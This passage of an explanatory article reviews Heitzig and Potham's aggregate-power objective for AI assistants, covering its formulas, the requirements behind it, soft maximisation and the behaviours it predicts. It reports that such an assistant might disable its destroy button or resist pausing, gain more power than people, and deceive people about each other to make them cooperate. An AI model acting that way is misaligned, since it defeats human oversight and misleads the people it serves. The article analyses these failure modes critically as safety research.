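| 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 | −0.02 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |

The first three rows have the same sum, but the aggregate falls as the gap between the two people grows. The last two rows show the blocked door example. Blocking the door raises the plain sum, but it would not raise the aggregate however much person A gained.

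The aggregate still allows small trades. If two people each have many options, the assistant may take one from the first person if doing so gives the second person two more. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, the assistant may take one from the first person only if the second gains at least five.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of requirements, many of them borrowed from welfare economics. Swapping people's names must not change the score, and more power for anyone must raise it. When the assistant compares two situations, people with the same power in both must not affect the result. Adding an all-powerful person must not change the score. Together with continuity, these requirements mean that the score must be built from a sum with one term per person.

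Two more requirements determine the form of each term. The ranking of situations must stay the same if every goal becomes harder to attain by the same factor, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that a person's total power across two unrelated situations be the sum of their power in each. Heitzig and Potham prove that only this formula satisfies all the requirements, up to the choice of units and of $\xi$.

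They then combine these scores over time:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(c_0 + \gamma_r c_1 + \gamma_r^2 c_2 + \cdots\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $c_k = 2^{-\eta P}$ is a penalty for the moment $k$ steps ahead, with $P$ measured at that moment. The penalty is large when people have little power, and the assistant tries to keep the total low. The assistant's discount factor is $\gamma_r$, $\eta$ sets how strongly it avoids variation in power over time, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and no discounting, the penalties for two moments at 2 bits add up to 0.5, while those for one moment at 4 bits and one at zero add up to 1.06. The assistant therefore prefers steady power to high power followed by none.

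The requirements also allow a formula that favours ups and downs in people's power and one that is neutral about them. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious formula because they want the assistant to even out people's power over time.

### Why not always take the best action?

If an assistant always took the action with the highest long-term score, it would avoid disempowering humanity as far as its model and its definition of power allowed. In the announcement of a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig calls this "guaranteed", but only relative to the model. The model may be wrong, and the formula may leave out something important about power. Heitzig and Potham therefore recommend soft maximisation, in which the assistant chooses at random but favours actions with higher scores:

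$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term score the assistant expects after action $a$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favours the highest-scoring action. If one of two actions scores 1 bit higher, the assistant picks it 67% of the time at $\beta_r = 1$ and 97% at $\beta_r = 5$.

This makes the assistant less likely to exploit an error in its model, but also less likely to act on a correct judgment, because the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. Small chances of bad actions also add up. If one action is good and 100 others each score 5 bits less, an assistant with $\beta_r = 1$ picks the good one only 24% of the time.

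The 2025 paper considers a switch that destroys the world. A softly maximising assistant would have some chance of flipping the switch whenever it could. The paper suggests that the assistant should plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but make fewer when it chooses an action.

### What would such an assistant do?

Heitzig and Potham make many predictions about their assistant, with very different levels of support.

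| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits the menu and asks for confirmation | Proved in small models with one person |
| Commits in advance to how it will respond | Proved for one perfectly rational person and a fully maximising assistant |
| Disables its destroy button but usually not its pause button | Calculated in one small model, with an apparent error |
| Usually splits resources equally and withholds means of self-harm | Calculated in small models, conjectured in general |
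| Gains more power than people, or misleads them about each other | Shown to be possible in constructed examples |
| Follows helpful social norms | Conjectured |
| Fetches a key, unlocks a door and moves out of the way | Simulated with one person |

The result about commitments explains why the assistant would follow instructions. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B and has two unlabelled buttons. They have to guess which to press and succeed half the time, so their individual power is −1 bit. If the assistant ignores the buttons and always does task A, they have 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to obey them, they can have up to 1 bit. The assistant therefore has a reason to tell people what their commands do and then carry them out. For an assistant that maximised empowerment, labelled and unlabelled buttons would score the same.

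The assistant is much more cautious about actions that a person can't undo. In an example from the 2025 paper, the assistant could give a pill that causes a permanent coma to a person who can attain about 100 goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, it supplies the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million at each step. That seems reasonable for a coma, but the same limit would apply to any permanent choice that removed as many of the person's later options.

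The assistant's attitude to being switched off depends on how useful it is. Heitzig and Potham's published limit of 1 in 11 for the pause button appears to be a mistake. In the 2025 version, they measured power in that calculation by the number of attainable goals. In the 2026 version, they call the same quantities bits but still use the formula for numbers of goals.

With the paper's own definition of the aggregate and $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, an assistant that adds $d$ bits leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of using it at each step is below about

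$$\frac{1}{2^d - 1}$$

An assistant that adds 2 bits will tolerate at most a one in three chance of being paused. For one that adds 10 bits, as in the paper's example, the limit is about one in 1,000, which is far stricter than the published figure. Each extra bit of help roughly halves the limit, so people would find it hardest to pause the assistants they rely on most.

The aggregate does not limit the assistant's own power. In another 2025 example, the assistant opens a series of boxes full of switches, most with labels only the assistant can read. It hands over the switches the person can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't help the person. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person. It would also flip its own switches if it had to do so to open the next box.

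The assistant may also have a reason to deceive people. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each attains their goal 75% of the time. If only one does, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds. If neither does, each succeeds one time in six. A person who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the assistant can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other will refuse. With $\zeta = 2$ (the preference for reliable goals) and $\xi = 1$, the aggregate is −1.83 when both cooperate, compared with −3.32 when only one does. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the assistant when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions, but they haven't tested this.

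The preference for equality applies to power, not resources. If a person's power in bits rises in proportion to their share of a resource, or more slowly, the assistant splits the resource equally. If power rises with the square of the share and there is one unit to divide, the assistant gives all of it to one person. With four units under the same rule, it splits them equally again, because its preference for equality now outweighs the extra total power it would create by giving everything to one person.

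The only simulation, from 2025, uses a grid with a locked door, much like those in earlier work on empowerment. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The simulation included only one person, so it didn't test the part of the aggregate meant to avoid inequality. Yang and colleagues' grids would be a natural place to test it.

### What does the aggregate require?

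If the assistant's model of human behaviour underestimates someone's abilities, the assistant will underestimate their power and give them too much priority over others. Heitzig and Potham also worry about "wishful thinking", where training produces a model that overestimates people's abilities, so the assistant could score well without helping anyone.

The list of goals matters more with several people than with one, because it affects comparisons between them. Suppose two people have the same abilities, but one person's list has "tea" while the other's has "tea in a blue cup" and "tea in a green cup". If the designer splits every goal on the second list this way, the second person appears to have an extra bit of power. The assistant will then favour the first person, even though their situations are the same.

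The designer also has to decide which people to count. Two people with 3 bits each give an aggregate of 2.00. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers the aggregate to 1.42, although nobody has lost anything. An assistant that updated its list of people as they were born and died would therefore have a reason to prevent births, and it would count some deaths as improvements. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this by using a fixed list, but they acknowledge that population ethics will become a problem in large settings.

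Treating everyone alike is also a poor fit for a personal assistant, whose user presumably expects to come first. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the assistant helps its user with their actual goals, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run. This seems closer to what users want, but it could leave the assistant with no permitted action if every option is expected to reduce aggregate power. It would also still let a bystander lose some power if others gained enough.

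Finally, someone has to choose $\xi$. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant won't take one person's last bit to benefit $k$ others who start with 1 bit each, as long as $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, this guarantee covers only $k = 1$. If there are two others, the assistant will take the person's last bit if doing so raises both of them above 2 bits.

Protecting one person against a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20, but this creates the opposite problem. An assistant with that setting would cut more than 780,000 people from eight options to four to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1. The requirements allow both values, so the designer has to decide how much a large group should give up for the person with the least power.
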